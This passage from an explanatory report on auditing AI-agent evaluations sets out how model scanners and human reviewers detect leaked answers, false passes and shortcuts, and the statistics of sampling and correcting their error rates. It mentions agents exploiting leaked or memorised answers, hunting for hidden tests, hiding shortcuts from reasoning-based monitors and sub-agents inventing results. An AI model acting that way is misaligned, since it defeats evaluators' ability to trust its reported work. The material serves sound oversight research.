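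If an agent ignores a leaked answer, its pass is genuine, although the item still needs repair. The pass is false if the agent uses the answer to write a solution it could plausibly have worked out itself. The transcripts can look the same in both cases. A person and a scanner would then label both transcripts clean, so the false pass doesn't count as a miss in the accuracy figures. The 0.70 sensitivity for leaked answers therefore applies only to leaks that people could see.

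Memorised answers cause the same difficulty. In a CVE-Bench run, Claude Opus 4.6 needed the secret key of a data-viewing program called D-Tale. Without looking for it, the agent wrote that the key was known to be "Dtale" and used it to break in. Both scanners and the human reviewer gave the run a 1 because it was unclear whether this was contamination or knowledge that a good hacker might have. Here the agent at least stated the fact it had remembered, but an agent that recalls a whole bug fix can present it as the result of reading the code.

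Other evidence exists outside the transcript. A transcript usually doesn't show how the scoring code works, so Mohl and colleagues consider scanners ill-suited to finding faults in that code. In the travel example, the search results didn't show whether prices were per night, so a reader needs the benchmark's documentation to know that the sub-agent misread them. A better model can't recover these facts from the transcript, but an evaluator can provide the grader's code and the benchmark's rules along with it.

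### Judges for the judges

If evaluators need a model to check a grader before they can trust it, it is unclear why they should trust the model without checking it too. They could add a second model to check the first, but each added model would need its own check. Pisupati and colleagues hope their dataset will help people build "meta-judges", models that score or filter the output of other judges, but someone would have to measure the accuracy of the meta-judges as well.

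Adding a second model did not help much in Mohl and colleagues' test. When they counted a leak if either model flagged one, sensitivity rose to 0.75 but precision was only 0.37. When they averaged the two grades and rounded down, precision rose to 0.64 but sensitivity fell to 0.39. Both methods had an F1 of 0.49, slightly below the 0.50 that each model achieved alone. On the tuning transcripts, averaging raised F1 from 0.51 to 0.59, mostly by removing false alarms, but it could not recover leaks that both models had missed.

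One reply is that the chain can stop early because spotting one behaviour is easier than doing the task, as Kirgis and colleagues argue. The evidence supports this when the behaviour is explicit and easy to define, as with refusals (the best example) and the simpler AgentHorizon items.

Models are much less reliable at finding root causes, which requires knowing what the agent should have done at each point. They manage this in less than a third of runs. In a related test, Hu and colleagues had agents take over their own failed runs partway through. GPT-5.5 completes 85% of the benchmark's tasks from a clean start, but it noticed something had already gone wrong in only 38% of the takeovers. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because GPT-5.5 had failed these tasks in all three attempts and was not asked to look for mistakes, but auditors most need a reliable reader for runs like these.

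Scanners can detect more problems when they are given narrower questions. Mohl and colleagues used one scanner to judge both whether a task was easy to guess and whether the agent had tried to guess. The models confused the two questions, so the researchers recommend a separate scanner for each. An auditor could similarly replace "Did the agent cheat?" with questions about whether it opened the test files, searched for the benchmark online or read later commits. The answers are easier to check, but the questions cover only the shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

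Evaluators don't have to check every judgement. With a large enough sample of human labels, they can estimate how often a scanner is wrong and correct the total. Suppose GPT-5.4 flags 200 of 1,000 runs for leaked answers, with the precision (0.39) and sensitivity (0.70) in the table. About 78 of the flags are real (200 × 0.39), and these are 70% of the visible leaks, so the full set contains about 111 visible leaks (78 ÷ 0.70). This correction works only if the error rates were measured on similar runs.

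Human judgment is the final check, and it is reasonable to rely on it when people agree. When they don't, as with root causes, evaluators can at least test whether the disagreement changes their conclusions. Zhang and colleagues recalculated their results 10,000 times, each time choosing one student's label at random for each agent run. RCTA's accuracy was usually between 21% and 26%, but it beat the other five methods every time.

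## How many runs people must still read

A model can label every run, but people must read some of the runs to measure its error rates. The number depends on what the evaluator wants to show. Reading about 60 runs can be enough to show that a problem isn't common, but measuring how often the model misses that problem can take a thousand.

### Ruling out a common problem

Suppose a reader goes through n randomly chosen runs and finds no false passes. If a share p of all runs are false passes, and the reader notices each one with a probability equal to their sensitivity, then each reading has a p × sensitivity chance of turning one up. The chance of finding none in n readings is (1 − p × sensitivity)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs this chance to be 5% or less, which gives

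n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p × sensitivity)

If the rate is 5% and the reader misses nothing, the result is 58.4, so 59 clean runs are enough. For small rates, 3 ÷ (p × sensitivity) gives almost the same answer.

| Problem rate to rule out | Perfect reader | Sensitivity 0.8 | Sensitivity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 2.5% | 119 | 149 | 239 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 1,871 | 2,995 |

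Mohl and colleagues used this method to plan their study, with 0.8 as a cautious guess for people and 0.5 for scanners. Ruling out a rate of 2.5% requires 119 and 239 runs, not the 99 and 199 they print, which are the numbers for 3%.

The formula assumes that the reader raises no false alarms, which is reasonable if somebody checks every flag. The sensitivity is harder to justify, because studies normally treat the human labels as the truth and so nobody has measured how many problems people miss in long transcripts. An evaluator who isn't sure that reviewers find 80% of false passes should plan for 119 readings instead of 74.

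An evaluator who is worried only about inflated scores can save time by sampling only passing runs. Suppose an agent passes 30% of its runs, and a reader who makes no mistakes finds nothing wrong with 59 random passes. False passes then probably make up less than 5% of all passes. In that case, the score is too high by less than 1.5 percentage points (30% × 5%).

Each agent needs its own sample, however, because some agents take shortcuts much more often than others. Suppose one agent in ten takes a shortcut in 30% of its runs and the others never do. The overall rate is 3%, and a sample of 59 runs drawn from all ten agents has about a 17% chance of containing no shortcuts. Reading 59 runs from each agent would avoid this problem, but those 590 runs would take nearly 400 hours to read at 40 minutes each.

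### Repeated attempts at the same item

The formula also assumes the runs are independent, meaning a problem in one run doesn't make a problem in another more likely. Repeated attempts at one item usually aren't independent. For example, if an item's answer is in a results file, an agent that finds it once will probably find it again.

Suppose a reviewer picks 12 items at random, reads all five attempts at each, and finds no leaks. If a leak affects either every attempt at an item or none, the 60 transcripts amount to only 12 independent checks, which rule out only leak rates above about 22%. Ruling out a rate of 5% with 60 clean transcripts would require leaks to occur independently in each attempt.

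Most cases fall between these extremes. Statisticians describe them with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if attempts at the same item are no more alike than attempts at different items, and 1 if they are always the same. With m attempts per item,

effective number of runs = number read ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With five attempts and a correlation of 0.5, the 60 transcripts provide as much information as 20 independent ones, enough to rule out rates above about 14%. Assuming that correlated runs are independent usually makes intervals too narrow, because similar runs carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Mohl and colleagues suggest that the assumption may instead make intervals too wide when a benchmark's items are highly correlated.

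An easy remedy is to read one attempt at each of 60 items. Evaluators can also draw runs at random from the complete set of transcripts if they only want to know how many of those runs have a problem. The random draw makes that calculation valid however the problems cluster, but it doesn't justify the same conclusion about new items or a new model.

### Why measuring a scanner takes more reading

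If the reader does find problems, the next step is to estimate how common they are. With a reader who raises no false alarms, the margin of error at 95% confidence is approximately

1.96 × √(q(1 − q) ÷ n) ÷ sensitivity

where q is the share of runs in which the reader finds a problem. If the true rate is 10%, an estimate within 5 points takes 147 readings at a sensitivity of 0.95, 177 at 0.8 and 292 at 0.5. Mohl and colleagues suggest about 200 as a general target. At a sensitivity of 0.8, that gives a margin of about 8 points even if 40% of runs have the problem.

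Measuring a scanner's sensitivity takes much more reading, because only runs that contain the problem can show how often the scanner misses it. If the true sensitivity is 0.85, the margin of error is about 7 points with 100 confirmed problems and about 16 points with 20. Mohl and colleagues give 8.5 points for 100 problems, which fits a sensitivity of 0.75.

To find 100 runs with a given problem in a random sample, people would have to read about 1,000 runs if one in ten has the problem, and about 10,000 if one in a hundred does. At 40 minutes per run, that would take about 667 hours in the first case and 6,667 in the second. Dubois and colleagues list the right size for a validation set as an open question. It has no general answer, partly because the size needed depends on how rare the problem is.

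### Reading flagged and unflagged runs

Evaluators can find problems faster by running the scanner first and reading more of the runs it flags. In this method, called stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the runs into groups, reads a random sample from each group, and weights each run read by the size of its group divided by the number of runs read from that group.

Suppose a scanner flags 100 of 1,000 runs. People read 25 flagged runs and find 15 real problems, then read 25 unflagged runs and find one.

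| Group | Runs | Read | Problems found | Weight | Estimated problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 25 | 15 | 4 | 60 |
| Unflagged | 900 | 25 | 1 | 36 | 36 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 16 | | 96 |

The scanner found an estimated 60 of 96 problems, so its sensitivity is 62.5%. Without the weights, it would seem to have found 15 of 16, or 94%.

The estimate depends heavily on one transcript. If the sample had not included that unflagged run, or the reviewer had overlooked its problem, the estimate would have been 60 problems and a sensitivity of 100%. If the reviewer had found two problems instead of one, it would have been 132 problems and 45%. One problem in 25 runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, or between about 1 and 183 missed problems among the 900 unflagged runs. Even if the reviewer had found no problems in the 25 runs, there could still be about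 100 among the 900.

Reading more unflagged runs is usually the best way to improve the estimate of the total number of problems. The most efficient split divides the readings between the two groups in proportion to each group's size times the standard deviation of its labels. In this example, that means reading about 11 flagged runs and 39 unflagged ones. The standard error of the total falls from about 37 problems to 32, so 50 readings are still too few for a precise estimate.

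Splitting the unflagged group can help more. On Mohl and colleagues' scale, for example, the unflagged runs include those graded 1, for ambiguous evidence. If most missed problems are in runs graded 1, an evaluator can read many of those and fewer graded 0. Dubois and colleagues also recommend including both passing and failing runs and every category in the rubric.

The weights are valid only if the reviewer chooses runs at random within each group. A run that someone picked because it looked suspicious can't represent 35 others. The evaluator can still count it by putting all such runs in a separate group, reading every one and giving each a weight of 1.

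Mohl and colleagues aimed to read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged runs per benchmark for each scanner. Even so, they did not reach their target of about 100 confirmed problems for any scanner. The most they confirmed was 62, for the scanner that looks for leaked answers.

### Correcting a scanner's count

To correct a scanner's count for its known error rates, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

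problem rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

GPT-5.4's scanner for leaked answers had a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.84. If it flags 200 of 1,000 runs, the estimated leak rate is 0.04 ÷ 0.54, or 7.4%, which is 74 runs. The earlier calculation gave 111 for the same 200 flags because it used the scanner's precision, which applies only if leaks are as common as they were in Mohl and colleagues' transcripts. The estimate of 74 is better because it doesn't depend on that condition, though it is valid only if the scanner's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the new runs.

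Small errors in the specificity change the estimate a lot when problems are rare. Mohl and colleagues' 95% interval for this scanner's specificity was 0.82 to 0.86. Replacing 0.84 with 0.82 lowers the estimate to 38 leaks, and replacing it with 0.86 raises it to 107. If the scanner had flagged 150 runs, the formula would have given a negative number.

The correction can give a less precise estimate than ignoring the scanner. Suppose the evaluator reads 200 random runs to measure the scanner's error rates, then corrects its count for all 1,000 runs. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. If the evaluator instead reported the share of the 200 runs that had problems, the margin would be about 4 points.

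Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than human reading alone, assuming that the scanner can label an unlimited number of runs. If the scanner's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the problem has to affect between 17% and 83% of runs. If both are 95%, the range is about 6% to 94%, and if both are 99%, about 1% to 99%. Scanners for rare problems therefore have to be extremely accurate before this correction saves any reading. Lee and colleagues tested seven model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

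Reusing a judge's error rates from one agent to correct another agent's results is also risky. Fiedler (2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*) found a case where this reversed a comparison between two models, with a confidence interval that seemed to rule out the correct answer. The judge's error rates differed between the two models, and the correction magnified the difference. The magnification grows as the correction's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, approaches zero.

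An audit could easily go wrong by assuming that a scanner has the same error rates on every agent. Suppose two agents each take shortcuts in 20% of runs, but only the first mentions them in its reasoning. A scanner with a specificity of 95% might catch 80% of the first agent's shortcuts and 40% of the second's, so it would flag 20% and 12% of their runs. Correcting both figures with the scanner's error rates on the first agent gives 20% and 9.3%, so the second agent would seem about half as likely to take shortcuts.

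### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine many model labels with a few human ones. The evaluator takes the share of all runs that the scanner flagged, then adds the average difference (human label minus scanner label) in a random sample of runs that people have read.

For example, suppose a scanner flags 10% of 1,000 runs. In a random sample of 100 of the 1,000 runs, it flags 12 and people find problems in 11. The rate people find is 1 percentage point below the scanner's, so the estimated problem rate for all 1,000 runs is 10% − 1%, or 9%. This is lower than the 11% people found in the sample because the sample has a slightly larger share of flagged runs than the full set, so it probably has a slightly larger share of problems too.

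A refined version called PPI++ lets the evaluator decide how much to rely on the scanner:

problem rate = human rate in sample + λ × (scanner rate in all runs − scanner rate in sample)

If λ is 1, this is the calculation above. If λ is 0, the scanner has no influence and the estimate is 11%. The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a poor scanner harms the estimate much less than it can with the Rogan–Gladen formula. Fiedler found in simulations that PPI++ stayed fairly reliable as the judge got worse. However, each agent needs its own human labels.

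Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how much the scanner helps:

effective readings = human readings ÷ (1 − r²(1 − human readings ÷ all runs))

Here, r is the correlation between the scanner's labels and people's. Arawjo recommends an r² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge whose r² is below 0.2. The table applies the formula to GPT-5.4's accuracy in Mohl and colleagues' tests, assuming that people read 100 of 1,000 runs.

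| Problem | Approximate r² | What 100 human readings are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Guessable tasks | 0.47 | 174 readings |
| Leaked answers | 0.18 | 120 readings |
| Tool failures | 0.10 | 109 readings |
| Unclear answer formats | 0.07 | 107 readings |

Only the scanner for guessable tasks meets Arawjo's recommendation. The other three save so little reading that the evaluator might as well estimate the rate from human labels alone, although the scanners could still help people find examples. With a scanner as accurate as the one for refusals, reading 100 runs could give a more precise estimate than reading 900 without a scanner.

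Prediction-powered inference requires people to label a random sample of runs. The evaluator must not have used those runs to write or adjust the scanner's prompt, or the correction will be too small. Arawjo suggests at least 30 human labels per agent, with 15 as the minimum. Even 30 is too few for rare problems. If 5% of runs have a problem, a random sample of 30 has a 21% chance of missing it.

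If people and the scanner agree on all 30 runs, the method would treat the scanner as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary runs to the sample, one with a false alarm and one with a missed problem, so that the calculation allows for some error. The interval then better reflects the uncertainty, but the added runs can't show how many problems the scanner misses.

The correction is still needed when human and model labels agree closely. In one of Arawjo's simulations, the labels had a kappa of 0.81, which many researchers would consider excellent. Comparing two equally good systems using the raw model labels would still have shown a statistically significant difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%, because the model's remaining errors favoured one of the systems.

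Before they see any results, evaluators also have to decide which runs to read. An auditor who reads a few runs by each agent and then concentrates on the agent that looks worst is no longer using a fixed sampling plan. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on the method assumes a fixed plan, although newer versions allow adaptive choices.

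Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference can go wrong if problems are more common in the labelled sample than in the full set, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula remains valid as long as the scanner's error rates are the same in both. An evaluator who can draw a fresh random sample from the runs under audit should probably use prediction-powered inference. The Rogan–Gladen formula is more useful when the only human labels come from an older collection of runs, provided the scanner has the same error rates on those runs as on the ones under audit.

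### AISI's statistical framework for model judges

Neither correction explains why people and models disagree. Researchers at AISI developed a framework for this, which Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe. It uses regression to separate the influences on a label. For a yes-or-no label, a version could look like this:

log-odds of a flag = baseline + reader + agent + item + (reader × agent) + (reader × item)

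The reader term measures how strict each person or model is on average. The agent and item terms measure how often readers flag each agent or item. The reader × agent and reader × item terms show whether a reader is unusually strict or lenient with one agent or item. For instance, the reader × agent term will show if a model flags its own developer's agent less often than people do.

The item term also helps with repeated attempts, because the regression can estimate how much of the variation comes from the item instead of treating each attempt as independent evidence. The regression can treat readers similarly, with each person's strictness varying around an average for people and each model's around an average for models. The strictness estimate for a reader who labelled only a few runs is then based partly on other readers' labels, which makes it more stable.

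The framework is Bayesian, so the evaluator starts with a range of plausible values for each term and uses the data to narrow it. Every estimate then comes with a range, including measures of agreement between readers. In one example, agreement between people and models was worse than chance. It rose substantially after the researchers removed the average difference in strictness, so people and models had mostly disagreed about how strictly to grade, not about which answers were better. An evaluator who found this pattern in an audit could clarify the rubric instead of replacing the scanner.

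All of the examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how well it performs on real agent runs. The regression needs people and models to label some of the same runs, and it can't determine whose labels are right unless the evaluator assumes the people's are. If people have labelled only one agent's runs, the data can't show whether the model is biased against another agent. When a problem is very rare, the results may depend mostly on the ranges the evaluator assumed at the start. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* describes what appears to be a later version of the method, which researchers can also use to reduce the biases they find.

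### When an evaluation has only a few enormous runs

Sampling reduces the number of runs people must read but doesn't make each run shorter. At 40 minutes per transcript, reading 59 runs takes about 39 hours, or one working week. If each transcript took 65 hours, the lower estimate for the 13-million-token research run, reading 59 would take more than 3,800 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

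Small evaluations require somewhat fewer readings, because each reading covers a larger share of the runs. A model's MirrorCode entry, for example, has 90 runs. If a reader who never misses a problem reads 40 of them and finds none, that is enough to rule out problems in five or more of the 90. But each of those 40 runs can contain up to seven days of an agent's work.

Sampling has almost no benefit when there are only a handful of runs. CRUX's shadow evaluations had five. If a perfect reader found no problems in any of them, the evaluator would know that those five runs were clean, but future runs by the same agents could still have a problem rate of up to 45%. Reading fewer than five would save time but leave some of the main results unchecked.

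### Sampling within a run

The remaining option is to read only part of each run. In principle, the same formula applies to steps instead of runs. The main agent in the research run made 554 tool calls. If a reviewer checked 59 of them at random and found nothing wrong, they could conclude that fewer than 5% of the calls had a problem. But that still allows up to 27 bad calls, and one can be enough to invalidate the result. The reviewer would have to read 95% of the calls to have a 95% chance of including that one.

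Random steps are more useful for questions about the whole run, such as how much time the agent spent debugging or how often it checked its own work. They can also catch long-lasting behaviour. If an agent spends at least 20 consecutive calls looking for the hidden tests, a reviewer who reads every twentieth call will read at least one of those calls. This takes only about 28 readings, but the reviewer must recognise what the agent is doing from a single call.

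Errors that involve two distant steps, like the one in the website run described earlier, are much harder to catch. A reviewer who reads a random third of the steps has about a one-in-nine chance of seeing both.

Sub-agents are a more natural unit, because each one has its own instructions and reports a result. A reviewer of the research run could read everything the main agent did and a random 20 of the 79 sub-agents. If all 20 had reported their results honestly, the reviewer could be 95% confident that fewer than ten of the 79 had misreported theirs. Up to nine could still have invented results, and the main agent might have put any of those in the paper.

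A scanner can help here as it does with whole runs. The evaluator splits the transcript into segments, has the scanner label them, and asks people to read some flagged and some unflagged segments. The evaluator then uses the weights to estimate how many segments contain a problem. This works for problems that fit inside one segment, such as a search for the benchmark's answers, but not for those a reader can see only by comparing two segments.

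A reviewer deciding whether a pass is genuine usually does better to start from the submission than from a random step. The reviewer can trace each answer or result back through the files and commands that produced it. For an agent that submits one number, this may mean reading only a few dozen steps of a very long run. A research paper can contain hundreds of results, so the reviewer might trace the most important ones and a random sample of the rest. This can catch an invented result or a copied answer, but not an unauthorised action that did not affect the submission.
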